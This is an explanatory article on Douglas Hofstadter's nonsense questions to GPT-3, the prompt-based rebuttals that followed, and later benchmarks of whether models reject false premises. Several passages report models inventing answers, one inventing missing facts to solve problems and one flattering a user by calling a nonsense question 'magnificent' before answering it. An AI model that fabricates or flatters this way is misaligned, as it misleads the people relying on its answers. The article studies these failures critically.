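# Douglas Hofstadter's nonsense questions to GPT-3 and his later fear of AI

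## The June 2022 essay and its nine questions

Douglas Hofstadter is an American cognitive scientist best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about self-reference in logic, art and music. In June 2022 he argued in The Economist that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had no concepts behind its fluent prose. As evidence, he gave a handful of absurd questions that GPT-3 had answered seriously, such as what fried eggs eat for breakfast. Other people soon got different answers by changing the text before the questions, and later models rejected such questions without special prompting. In 2023 Hofstadter said that progress in AI terrified him.

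Hofstadter thought artificial minds were possible, though he did not think GPT-3 was one. He has long held that creativity, humour, consciousness and the other remarkable properties of minds emerge from trillions of tiny computational processes in the brain. If that is right, a computer could in principle have them too. In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), he wrote about the self-reference by which a system comes to represent itself, which he calls a "strange loop" and takes to be what an "I" is.

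Hofstadter had made this complaint before GPT-3, in "The Shallowness of Google Translate", published in The Atlantic in January 2018. Its subtitle, quoted in Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate*, mentions "simple tests" that show how far the program is from real understanding. One test, reproduced in New Savanna's *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018), describes a couple who own everything in pairs: his car and her car, his towels and hers. French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner's sex, so "sa voiture" can mean either car, and a translator who has pictured the couple must find another way to distinguish the cars. Hofstadter wrote that Google Translate was not reading in the human sense but "processing text". Shallit (2018), in *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI*, replied that this was like denying that an aeroplane flies because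 it doesn't flap its wings, and that the important question is whether the translation is good.

In August 2022, two months after the Economist essay, Hofstadter fed a paragraph of pseudo-Swedish to three translation programs. They produced three serious-sounding but incompatible English versions, which he printed with delight in *Wacky Jabber*, published in Inference. He had tested GPT-3 the same way, by entering nonsense and checking whether anything in the output showed that it had been recognized as nonsense.

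### GPT-3 in the spring of 2022

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. It writes by adding one predicted piece, then predicting again from the longer text. The text that a user supplies is the prompt, and the output continues or answers it. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, does this with 175 billion weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The procedure treats a question like any other text. The model tends to produce an answer because answers usually followed questions in the internet text it learned from. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledges that predicting the next word is a different job from doing what a user wants. Users had to coax GPT-3 into tasks with carefully built prompts.

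By the time of the essay, GPT-3 also existed in an instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning is further training, on examples and human ratings, that makes a language model follow requests instead of just continuing text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did it. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked batches of four to nine outputs for the same prompt. The researchers used those rankings to train another network to predict which output a person would prefer, then adjusted the language model to produce outputs that this network scored highly. Raters preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the untuned GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI made tuned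 models the default on its service in January 2022.

### Two essays on one day

*Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* appeared on 9 June 2022. Hofstadter is its only author, but he invented the questions with David Bender, whom he introduces as a colleague, and the printed exchanges label the questioners "Dave & Doug". He begins by admiring what neural networks can do, from driving cars to predicting how proteins fold, and says he had never expected, or wished, to see any of it in his lifetime. He disagrees, however, with people, some of them cognitive scientists, who had begun to suggest that artificial consciousness was close.

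The Economist ran a companion piece the same day that leaned towards the opposite view. In *Artificial neural networks are making strides towards consciousness*, Agüera y Arcas (2022) reported his conversations with LaMDA, a language model with 137 billion weights built at Google, where he worked. He told it a story about three children in a playground, in which Lucy gives Mateo a dandelion while glancing at Ramesh, and Mateo squashes it. LaMDA's replies included that Lucy might feel slighted and that Ramesh might be pleased she had learned something about Mateo. Another reply described a crushed yellow flower in Mateo's hand, although the story had not mentioned the colour. Agüera y Arcas wrote that such exchanges had made him feel the ground shift under his feet. He argued that a network has to learn to model people, including what one person believes about another's beliefs, to predict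 dialogue well.

Each man chose which of his conversations to print. They used different models, and neither tried his questions on the other's. Two days later the Washington Post reported that Google had suspended an engineer, Blake Lemoine, for arguing that LaMDA might be sentient. Within days, The Economist's explainer *Could artificial intelligence become sentient?* drew on both essays and extended Hofstadter's result about GPT-3 to AI models in general. It used one of his questions to show that creative nonsense can dispel a model's apparent cleverness.

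### The nine exchanges

Hofstadter printed nine questions with GPT-3's answers. The table groups them by what is wrong with each question rather than in his original order.

| What the question asked | GPT-3's answer | The trouble with it |
|---|---|---|
| What fried eggs eat for breakfast | Toast and fruit | Category error: eggs do not eat |
| How many pieces of sound a cumulonimbus cloud contains | Around 1,000 | Category error: sound does not come in pieces |
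| When the Golden Gate Bridge made its second trip across Egypt | October 2016 | False presupposition: there was no first trip |
| When Egypt made its second trip across the bridge | 13 October 2017 | False presupposition, and an impossible event as well |
| How many cumulus clouds a mile-high vase holds | About 1,500 | Impossible object |
| How many parts the Andromeda galaxy breaks into under a grain of salt | An infinite number | Impossible event: nobody can drop salt on a galaxy |
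| How many parts a violin breaks into under a jelly bean | Four | Odd, with a true answer: it does not break |
| Why President Obama's number of friends is not prime | Because he is not a prime number | Odd, with a true answer that nobody knows: the number may well be prime |
| The world record for walking across the English Channel | 18 hours and 33 minutes | Odd, with a true answer: there is no such record |

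A nonsense question, in the strict sense, is grammatical but has no sensible direct answer, because it mixes categories or assumes something impossible. A false presupposition is something untrue that a question takes for granted. The boundaries between the groups are not sharp. Logic does not forbid a vase a mile high, and one could answer the galaxy question by saying that a grain of salt would make no difference to a galaxy. The sorting still matters because the best reply differs from group to group. The right response to the question of what eggs eat is that it makes no sense. The jelly bean question needs no such reply, since a small child could say that the violin will be fine. GPT-3's answer, "four," is a plain mistake about the physical world. If anything, it is better evidence against GPT-3 than the answer about eggs, because the question had a good direct answer.

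The answers also follow a pattern. The "when" question got a date, the "how many" question got a quantity, and the question about eggs got breakfast food. The Channel answer would be unremarkable if the question had been about swimming. Only the Obama answer is itself a category error, because it treats him as something that could have been a prime number. The answers have the form of answers to sensible questions, which is roughly what one would expect from a system built to predict what comes next. They are more orderly than Hofstadter suggests when he describes GPT-3 as "babbling randomly" once its text runs out.

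### From straight answers to no concepts

Hofstadter's main argument starts from the idea that someone who has the concepts of a bridge and a country knows, without having read it anywhere, that nobody carries a bridge across a country. Questions that combine concepts in nonsensical ways should therefore expose a system that lacks them. GPT-3 gave straight answers to all nine questions, and Hofstadter concludes that it has no concepts, only an unimaginably large quantity of absorbed text. In his view, its answers are good where that text covers the subject, but the text contained nothing about dropping things on the Andromeda galaxy, so its answer to that question was empty.

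Hofstadter also calls GPT-3's answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea. It gave no sign of noticing that it lacked the knowledge to answer. This is a separate criticism from cluelessness alone, because a person who knows nothing about Andromeda may say so.

Hofstadter also explains why people came away impressed. He says most of them ask GPT-3 easy questions whose answers are already in public text, then mistake a correct answer for thought. There is a good deal of truth in this, and as advice to anyone testing a language model, it is the soundest part of the essay. But the picture of a system drawing on a "vast database" is too simple. Sejnowski (2022), in *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, points out that these networks train on far more text than their weights could store, so they must form some compressed internal representation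 of it, which lets them respond to sentences they have never encountered. GPT-3's nine answers do not settle the disputed question of whether such a representation deserves to be called a "concept".

Hofstadter's argument is weak where it infers from GPT-3's straight answers that the model lacked the relevant concepts. It assumes that a system with the concept of an egg would use it to object. Sejnowski remarks that if a person had given the same replies, one might suppose that the person was playing along with the joke. A next-word predictor might also answer straight because the most likely continuation of a question in a quiz-like format is an answer. Neither possibility shows that GPT-3 had concepts, but both mean that it could have given straight answers with or without them. The test therefore needs a second condition in which the model has some reason to object. Hofstadter reports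 none, and others soon supplied one by changing the prompt.

### Consciousness and the forecast

Hofstadter makes a different argument about consciousness, the subject of the essay's title. He says a conscious system would have to know its own behaviour, leanings, strengths and weaknesses as well as you or I know ours. This is his idea of the strange loop again. The nine questions are relevant to this argument only because a system that cannot tell when it is babbling lacks at least one piece of self-knowledge.

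Hofstadter separates the two arguments. He grants that networks combining language with sight, hearing and physical action might eventually form flexible concepts and might "recognise absurd inputs for what they are", but in his view even that would not amount to consciousness. Failing the questions can therefore count against a system, but a later model that rejected all nine would gain no support from doing so and would not weaken his second argument. His first argument is more vulnerable. His concession covers only systems that see, hear and act, and he doesn't discuss what a model trained on text alone might come to do.

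Hofstadter and Agüera y Arcas were closer in their views of what consciousness is than their headlines suggest. Agüera y Arcas describes it as what it is like to model ourselves and others, so he, like Hofstadter, puts self-representation at the centre. They disagreed about how much of consciousness word prediction could produce, and so about how far off conscious AI was.

Hofstadter estimated that the strange loop was "at least decades away", perhaps more, but gave no date beyond "eventually" for the recognition of absurd questions. Before giving the estimate, he said that his record as a forecaster was not impressive, and afterwards he asked readers not to hold him to it, because the world was changing faster than he had ever expected. Those hedges deserve some weight, given that by June 2023 he was saying something very different in an interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes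 his mind on deep learning and AI*.

### What Hofstadter did not report

Hofstadter does not give the full prompt in the essay, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. Readers cannot tell whether an instruction or sample exchanges came before the questions, or whether each question followed the previous ones in a single session. This could matter because the two Egypt questions are adjacent and both answers fall in October. The first answer may still have been in the prompt when GPT-3 produced the second, or the match may be a coincidence. Sejnowski states that Hofstadter primed GPT-3 with a series of nonsense questions. That may be true, but Hofstadter does not say so in the essay.

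Hofstadter also does not name the version. In June 2022, "GPT-3" could mean the original model or one of the tuned models that had become the default. If it was the original, it would have given straight answers by continuing the text. If it was a tuned model, a known flaw may explain the answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model sometimes accepted a false premise in an instruction, and they suspected that too few of the training prompts contained one.

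The essay also omits the model's settings. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible next pieces of text, and the user can set how often the software picks an unlikely one, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. When Sejnowski asked for the record for walking across the Channel, the answer was 10 hours and 33 minutes, eight hours less than the answer Hofstadter got.

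Hofstadter calls the nine "sample exchanges" and says that he and Bender had invented all sorts of probes, but the nine don't show how many of those probes got a sensible reply. Nine failures are enough to show that GPT-3 did not reliably notice nonsense, but the claim that it had no concepts at all needs something like a failure rate. People also focused on different things that summer. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, recalls email exchanges about GPT-3 in which Hofstadter was among those more struck by its blunders, while Aaronson was more struck by its abilities.

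In the essay, Hofstadter does not compare GPT-3 with anyone.

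## Whether a different prompt changes the answers

On 15 June 2022, six days after the essay, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong called "rictic" published *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*. The post describes giving GPT-3 Hofstadter and Bender's questions after a warning that allowed the model to object to them. It was popular, with 237 points from readers' votes listed on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum.

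rictic tested text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, at its default settings. Willison (2022) published the exact wording of the short prompt that July in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*. In it, rictic told the model to expect a series of questions, to reply "yo be real" to nonsense, and to answer any question "about something that actually happened". A coin flip decided whether each question was real or nonsense. The post contains the complete output of the only attempt, from which rictic concluded that GPT-3 could reliably tell the two kinds apart. Alexander (2022) wrote in his newsletter, in *Links for June*, that if you ask GPT-3 nicely to call out silly questions, it's "perfectly able to do that".

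This was a better experiment than Hofstadter's. Because the coin chose the kind of question, the model could not do well by giving the same reply every time or by alternating, and nobody could accuse rictic of picking the best exchanges. But it was one run of a partly random process, and rictic still chose the questions themselves, which matters if the sensible ones were all about everyday facts.

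A commenter noticed that rictic had not asked one of the original nine questions, which was about the world record for walking across the English Channel. Gwern Branwen, a writer who had been publishing experiments with GPT-3 since 2020, added it to rictic's transcript. Despite the warning, the model replied that the record was 14 hours and 45 minutes, set in 1994. Gwern argued that the question is not nonsense, because an asylum seeker really did walk from France to England, through the Channel Tunnel, in about 11 hours. If so, the model only got a fact wrong. Another commenter reasonably replied that if GPT-3 had said nobody has done it because people can't walk on water, it would have been wrong about the asylum seeker but would have shown some understanding of the world.

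### The same dispute in 2020

Lacker (2020) had done almost all of this in July 2020, two years before Hofstadter, in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. He began his sessions with OpenAI's suggested prompt for questions and answers, which gave five factual questions with correct replies. He then asked how many eyes a blade of grass has (one, according to GPT-3) and how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen (two). When he asked whether it understood these questions, it said yes. He advised anyone judging a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, to include some nonsense questions, as Hofstadter later did.

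Nick Cammarata of OpenAI answered on Twitter that it all depended on the text before the conversation. He changed Lacker's prompt to describe a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and he added two examples of nonsense. The new prompt worked, and Lacker linked to the result and warned his readers that GPT-3's behaviour "can change drastically with different prompts". Hofstadter gave his readers no such warning. The technique was easy to miss because, as Reynolds and McDonell noted in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), people shared such techniques mainly on blogs and social media.

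Cammarata had tried only a few prompts and might have been lucky, so Sabeti tested the idea on 51 questions in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020). He put more examples into the prompt, both sensible and nonsensical, and set GPT-3 to always choose the most likely next piece of text. He also deleted each question before asking the next, so no answer could influence a later one.

| Kind of question | Sorted correctly | Example, with GPT-3's reply |
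|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 10 of 10 | Who invented the light bulb: Thomas Edison |
| Less common or more complicated | 8 of 10 | The address of San Francisco City Hall: "yo be real" |
| Sensible, about something physically impossible | 6 of 6 | Whether a person can walk to Mars: yes |
| Sensible but unknowable | 5 of 10 | What Cleopatra ate for breakfast the day she met Caesar: "yo be real" |
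| Random characters, invented words or jumbled real ones | 9 of 9 | Whether you can "sneeze carpet jingle": "yo be real" |
| Category errors | 5 of 6 | How much red weighs: "yo be real" |

GPT-3 caught 14 of the 15 nonsense questions, but nine of the 15 were gibberish, which a program could flag without knowing anything about the world. The other six were category errors, which are much closer to Hofstadter's questions. GPT-3 missed one of these, about the volume of a square, and people probably make that mistake too.

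Sabeti counted the Mars answer as a success because he was scoring whether the model treated a sensible question as sensible. But four of the six answers in that row were false, including one that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox. A warning about nonsense did not prevent these errors, which are the same sort of mistake as saying that a jelly bean would break a violin into four parts.

Sabeti also found that the model had picked up accidental features of his examples. It labelled "How does a computer hard drive work?" nonsense, apparently because both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" examples fixed this. He then wrote eight sensible questions that resembled his nonsense examples, and GPT-3 labelled six of them nonsense, including one about why Hawaii has so many rainbows. His headline score for sensible questions, 29 out of 36, excludes these eight.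 So the model was sometimes matching words when it seemed to be detecting nonsense. It could not have done this at the start of rictic's session, because that prompt contained no examples.

The 2020 results show that GPT-3 could call out nonsense without contractors' help. *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3* (2022) argues that OpenAI was using its forty contractors to correct GPT-3's answers by hand, because the model knew nothing about the real world. Whatever the contractors added to text-davinci-002, Cammarata and Sabeti had got "yo be real" out of GPT-3 long before OpenAI made the tuned models its default.

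### How one bad answer leads to the next

Cammarata's explanation was that GPT-3 is "not trying to be right", only to continue the text. An objection becomes likely only when something earlier in the text allows for one.

Gwern added that bad answers reinforce one another. He read the essay as implying a single session, with each answer left in the prompt for the next question. Nothing in the prompt would have marked those answers as the model's own guesses rather than text a person had written. After a serious answer about when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time, the next answer will probably be serious too. Similarly, each "yo be real" can make another more likely.

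This is plausible, but it explains only the answers after the first. It also weakens rictic's case, because if answers within a session depend on one another, a run of correct objections is less convincing than the same number of separate successes. Sabeti avoided this problem by deleting each question.

Gwern's reruns show how much the settings mattered too. Another commenter tried rictic's prompt on two new, sensible questions: who Warren Harding's great-grandparents were, and how big the house was where the writer Lysander Spooner grew up. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" to both. The commenter suspected that it was a sophisticated lookup system that labeled anything it could not find as nonsense. Gwern asked the Harding question several times with the default amount of randomness and got a different answer nearly every time: two invented or misplaced couples, Harding's parents, and "yo be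 real".

He then changed the settings to generate twenty answers to each question and keep the one with the highest overall probability under the model. This time GPT-3 wrote that there was no record of anyone building an undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa, a good reply to a question that asked when the first one was built. It also wrote that there was no record of the size of Spooner's house. Gwern blamed the earlier failures largely on bad sampling and concluded that "the capability is there".

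That seems a little generous. The model still answered "yo be real" when asked whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla, although the question has a correct answer, which is no. Gwern accepted its figure of 40 chromosomes for the ginkgo tree, but another commenter found that ginkgos have 24. The last five answers all began "There is no record", which looks much like the session effect Gwern had just described. Some of them may have been right only because the model was repeating the phrase.

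The reruns relied on a general rule that Gwern had drawn from his work in 2020. A good answer proves that a model has some piece of knowledge, but a bad answer may only mean that the prompt was poor or the sampling unlucky, so the test is whether any prompt works. People also give absurd answers in surveys, and nobody concludes that they can't think. Perhaps 4% of respondents will agree that lizard people rule the earth, and some report having had a fatal heart attack.

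The rule works well against the claim that GPT-3 had no concepts at all, because a single real success would refute it. It is less useful for judging how well the model understood anything, since a defender can always propose another prompt, and at some point the person writing the prompt is supplying part of the answer. The comparison with surveys is also limited, because a few per cent of people answering carelessly is very different from a model that routinely answers nonsense questions as if they made sense.

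### Nonsense, or merely unusual

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had been misled by his choice of system before. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had looked for questions that GPT-3 would fail by trying them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a modified version of the model. According to Gwern, when Douglas Summers-Stay tried the failed questions on GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them.

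On 19 June 2022, four days after rictic's post, Davis (2022) published his own test. He suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense, and would therefore say "yo be real" to unusual questions that were meaningful. He also saw a flaw in the prompt, because people say things like "be real" both to nonsense and to questions that nobody could be expected to answer or would care about.

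Davis's prompt therefore allowed three replies: the answer, if the model knew it; "I don't know", if the question was meaningful but the model did not know the answer; and "yo be real", if the question was pure nonsense. He gave an example of each, using Hofstadter and Bender's question about pieces of sound in a cloud as the nonsense one. Sabeti had said in 2020 that it would be interesting to see whether anyone could teach GPT-3 the difference between ignorance and nonsense, and Davis was in effect trying to do that.

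He asked about 25 questions and published them all. GPT-3 called three meaningful questions nonsense, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system (there are nine muses and eight planets) and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. More than half of its replies were "I don't know", often to questions that most adults could answer at once, such as whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driving licence or whether anybody in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. It gave definite answers to seven questions, five of them correct. It correctly said there would be a solar eclipse in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, but one of its two mistakes was to say there would also be one on 7 April.

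Davis tried some of the same questions with rictic's exact prompt. GPT-3 still answered "yo be real" to the questions that had got that answer before, so his third category had not caused those errors. It now gave wrong answers to the questions it had previously answered with "I don't know". Based on a very small sample, he judged that GPT-3 was better than chance at telling the three categories apart but "certainly not reliable".

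However, his data only partly support his suspicion that GPT-3 was simply rejecting whatever was unusual. If it had been, it should have rejected the questions about the tomato on the driving licence and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*, but it answered "I don't know" to both. It also answered "I don't know" when asked the name of the prophet Amos's mother, but "yo be real" when asked the name of his pet lobster, which is the distinction Davis had asked for. Nearly all his questions were meaningful, so the test measured how often GPT-3 wrongly rejected meaningful questions and shows little about how much nonsense it would have accepted.

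A LessWrong commenter who used rictic's prompt found better support for Davis. GPT-3 answered 2 + 2 correctly but replied "yo be real" to a multiplication with eighteen decimal places. The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible, because it covered nonsense and things that actually happened, but not arithmetic.

### How much the warning gives away

Another commenter gave a reason why rictic's test, even at its most successful, might not answer Hofstadter. Nonsense questions are rare, so readers start with a very low expectation that any given question is nonsense, and they object only if the question itself gives them enough evidence to overcome that expectation. A reader who knows what bridges and countries are has plenty of evidence, but one who doesn't will assume that the question is fine, like a weak student who meets a trick question in an exam. Rictic told the model that some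 of the questions would be nonsense, which raised the expectation before it had seen any of them.

The commenter guessed that the probability of a question being nonsense, before reading it, was about 1 in 10,000 without the warning and about 1 in 3 with it, and supposed that a reader objects once that probability reaches 80%. By Bayes's rule, the odds that the question is nonsense after reading it equal the odds before, multiplied by the strength of the evidence. That strength is how many times more likely the reader would be to see this question if it were nonsense than if it were sensible.

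| | Starting odds of nonsense | Odds needed for 80% | Strength of evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a warning | 1 to 9,999 | 4 to 1 | 4 × 9,999, or about 40,000 |
| With a warning | 1 to 2 | 4 to 1 | 4 × 2 = 8 |

The warning raises the odds that a question is nonsense by a factor of 5,000, so evidence from the question itself has to raise them only by the remaining factor of eight. Simple tricks might be enough for that. "Obama" and "prime number" come from such different subjects that finding them in one sentence is a sign that something is wrong, and a program can detect this without any information about what a prime number is. The same tricks would be nearly useless without the warning. Suppose a program catches every nonsense question but also wrongly flags 1% of sensible ones. It will raise about a hundred false alarms for each nonsense question it catches if one question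 in 10,000 is nonsense, but only one for every fifty it catches if one in three is.

The figures are guesses, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. Even if one in a hundred questions asked without the warning were nonsense, the evidence that a particular question is nonsense would have to be about fifty times stronger than with the warning.

This argument is hard to use in defense of Hofstadter's conclusion because it treats GPT-3 as a reader who objects once sufficiently convinced that the questions are nonsense, whereas GPT-3 was predicting text. The commenter replied that predicting human text includes predicting when a human would object. That is true of text in general, but less true of a page that already consists of straight answers, whose writer has shown no inclination to object. If Hofstadter and Bender did ask their questions in one session, a person would have caught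 on after one or two, and GPT-3's failure to do so looks bad, but by then its own earlier answers were making further straight answers more likely.

Superficial tricks also don't explain everything GPT-3 did after a warning. Sabeti compared his category-error questions with sensible ones worded almost identically. When asked how many eyes a foot has, GPT-3 said "yo be real", but it answered two for a chicken and eight for a spider. It rejected a question about a pencil's kidneys and accepted one about a cow's. Since the questions have the same form, GPT-3 needed some information about which things have eyes and kidneys to tell them apart, even if it got that information only from which words tend to appear together.

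Hofstadter was right about how GPT-3 answered when the prompt didn't warn it about nonsense, and Lacker had seen the same thing in 2020. He was wrong to infer that nothing lay behind the answers, since the model could draw distinctions between sense and nonsense that its straight answers hadn't shown. But rictic's "reliably" was too strong. With a warning, GPT-3 could identify a good deal of nonsense, but it also rejected some sensible questions and got simple physical facts wrong. Objecting without a warning was still harder, and the first version of ChatGPT would be tested on this that winter.

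## How later models handle nonsense questions

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than six months after Hofstadter's essay. LawrenceC, a commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, reported that ChatGPT got all the questions right without the "yo be real" prompt, and linked to a tweet as evidence. Another commenter accepted this but pointed out that ChatGPT still often made things up, even though its human raters would presumably have preferred "I don't know" to a made-up answer.

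Later trials were just as informal. In 2023, someone who had come across an interview with Hofstadter tried a few of the questions on GPT-4, which answered them correctly. Someone else gave the free version of ChatGPT standing instructions to be duller and more useful, then posted its replies to all nine questions. It replied that fried eggs don't eat, that the Golden Gate Bridge has never crossed Egypt, and that a jelly bean would just bounce off the violin. It rightly did not call every question nonsensical. Asked about the mile-high vase, however, it wrongly replied that cumulus clouds are too big for a vase of any height. A small cumulus cloud is well under a mile tall.

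None of these people reported asking a question more than once. A model may also reject a question only because its training text included that question and an explanation of why it is silly, a problem known as contamination. This probably doesn't explain ChatGPT's first success. OpenAI said at the release that the underlying model had finished training in early 2022, before the essay came out, so the questions could have got in only during the later tuning. Contamination is a more serious worry for newer models, because the essay and the arguments about it are now part of the public text that companies train on, so new questions are a better test.

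### A hundred new questions

*BullshitBench v2*, which Peter Gostev published on GitHub as petergpt in 2026, has 100 new nonsense questions: 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. Gostev used 13 techniques to make nonsense sound reasonable, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong. One question, quoted in AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"*, asks how much of the variation in a company's quarterly EBITDA, a measure of profit, comes from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards.

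Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every reply. A reply gets 2 points for clearly rejecting the premise, 1 for raising a problem but going along with the premise, and 0 for treating the question as valid. The final score is the average of the three grades. According to Arena, which publishes rankings of AI models, the judges agree about 80% of the time. Arena's results cover 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, and the rate of clear pushback ranges from 2% to 91%.

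| Company | Earlier model | Clear pushback | Later model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 12% | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 48%, but its successor reached only 37%. In May 2026, petergpt added the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 of the questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. These results predate the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they are a poor guide to how the best current models perform.

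Gostev's 100 questions show how little Hofstadter's original nine could establish. GPT-4 had coped with Hofstadter's questions, but the newer GPT-4o clearly rejected only 12 of Gostev's.

Larger models tended to do better, but size explains only part of the difference in scores. DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion weights, scored 13%, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, scored 78%. Arena concludes that companies can train a model to reject nonsense, and that models don't gain this ability just by getting larger. That is a reasonable guess, though nobody in this comparison took one model and varied only its training.

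The test also includes no sensible questions, so a model that objected to all 100 would get a perfect score. Sabeti and Davis had avoided this problem with GPT-3 by including sensible questions.

### Why jargon is harder than eggs

A model can detect from the wording that a question about what fried eggs eat for breakfast is odd, because it conflicts with ordinary usage. Eggs appear in a great deal of text about breakfast, but as the food, and hardly anyone writes about an egg eating.

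The words in the EBITDA question, by contrast, belong together. Companies have invoices and dashboards, and analysts divide changes in profit among causes. The form of the question is also fine, since replacing the fonts and colours with prices and sales volumes would make it a normal piece of financial analysis. To reject it, a model has to check whether fonts could plausibly affect profits, which takes knowledge of how businesses work. Professions also coin new terms all the time, so an unfamiliar phrase may be made up or just new to the reader.

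By the LessWrong argument about starting odds, the model has much weaker evidence that the question is nonsense, and nobody has warned it to expect nonsense. A person might also be fooled, particularly outside their own field.

Technical vocabulary is probably not the whole explanation. Gostev's first version of the test had 55 questions on general subjects. The chat version of GPT-5.5 accepted 27 of them, about half, and clearly rejected only 8, whereas it accepted just over a quarter of the professional questions. Both sets were written to sound reasonable, while Hofstadter and Bender wrote their questions to be absurd.

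### Does the score measure detection?

The main objection to the test is that a model can detect nonsense and still get no points. A critique with the same main title, Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, examines 8,000 graded replies and the instructions to the judges. Under those instructions, judges give 0 to a reply that reinterprets a nonsensical term as a metaphor and then answers. In one example, Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that "fiduciary intensity" was not a standard legal term, offered a definition, and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave it 0, the same score as a reply that shows no sign of detecting the nonsense.

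To find out how common this was, Orbis searched the failed replies for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 194 of 3,242, or about 6%. A wider search that counted words like "metaphor" raised the figure to about 25%, but those words were more common in failed replies than in successful ones, so Orbis rightly treats 6% as the defensible figure.

The objection is fair, but accounting for it changes the results very little. If those 194 replies had earned 1 point instead of 0, the average for OpenAI's models would have risen from 0.769 to 0.782 out of 2, and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364. There is also a good argument for the strict scoring, which Orbis accepts. Someone who asks about an invented medical concept and gets a detailed treatment plan may be harmed whether or not the model noticed the invention. But Hofstadter's argument was about what GPT-3 had concepts of, so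 what matters for it is whether a model notices the nonsense, and a score for clear pushback can only understate how often models do.

The judges are another source of error. At least one of the three disagreed with the others on 30% of the replies, more than Arena's 80% agreement implies, apparently because the project counts disagreements more narrowly. GPT-5.2 also rated OpenAI's models noticeably higher than the other two judges did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the top score in Arena's results, rated Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other judges did, so favouritism by the Claude judge doesn't explain Anthropic's lead.

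### When reasoning makes it worse

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply. Arena found that this didn't reliably help with nonsense questions. Several families of models did worse with reasoning switched on, even though they had more chances to notice that fonts don't affect profits. Arena suggests that training for reasoning rewards a model for solving whatever problem it gets, so the model puts the extra effort into constructing an answer.

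Orbis offers a different explanation. Among 25 comparisons of the same model at different reasoning levels, reasoning helped in 8, hurt in 11 and made no clear difference in 6. Reasoning tended to make Claude's replies shorter and other models' replies longer, and the judges mark a reply down when the answer outweighs the objection. On one legal question, Gemini 3 Pro without reasoning began by saying there was "zero attributable elasticity" and got full marks. With reasoning, it called the question magnificent, constructed an answer from psychology, and got 0. According to Orbis, the second reply shows a deeper understanding that the scoring missed. But the reply looks more like the failure Gostev was trying to measure, since people who are told their question is magnificent are unlikely to conclude that it is nonsense.

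A larger study supports the suspicion about reasoning. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, including more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. They measured abstention, meaning declining to give a definite answer because nobody knows it, because the question rests on a false premise, or because necessary information is missing. Information is missing, for example, when a question asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the prescription in milligrams per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

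To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less often when they should have. They did worse even on mathematics, the subject in which reasoning training helps most. The researchers made some of the mathematics questions by deleting the background from ordinary problems, leaving only the final question. The models often invented the missing facts and solved the problem anyway.

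The 24% comes from only two pairs of models, both derived from systems that are now old, but a second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers cut off one model's reasoning at different lengths, from 512 to 4,096 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). With more reasoning, it solved more of the solvable problems, but it declined to answer the unsolvable ones no more often, and sometimes less often. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. It did better than the non-reasoning GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises, which are the study's closest match to the question about the bridge and Egypt.

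AbstentionBench also includes answerable questions, so a model can't succeed by objecting to everything. The models rarely abstained on these, and their main error was answering questions they should have declined. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no benefit from size, unlike Arena. Versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion weights had nearly the same average score. The results may differ partly because missing information is harder to notice than a bad premise, since nothing in the text is wrong.

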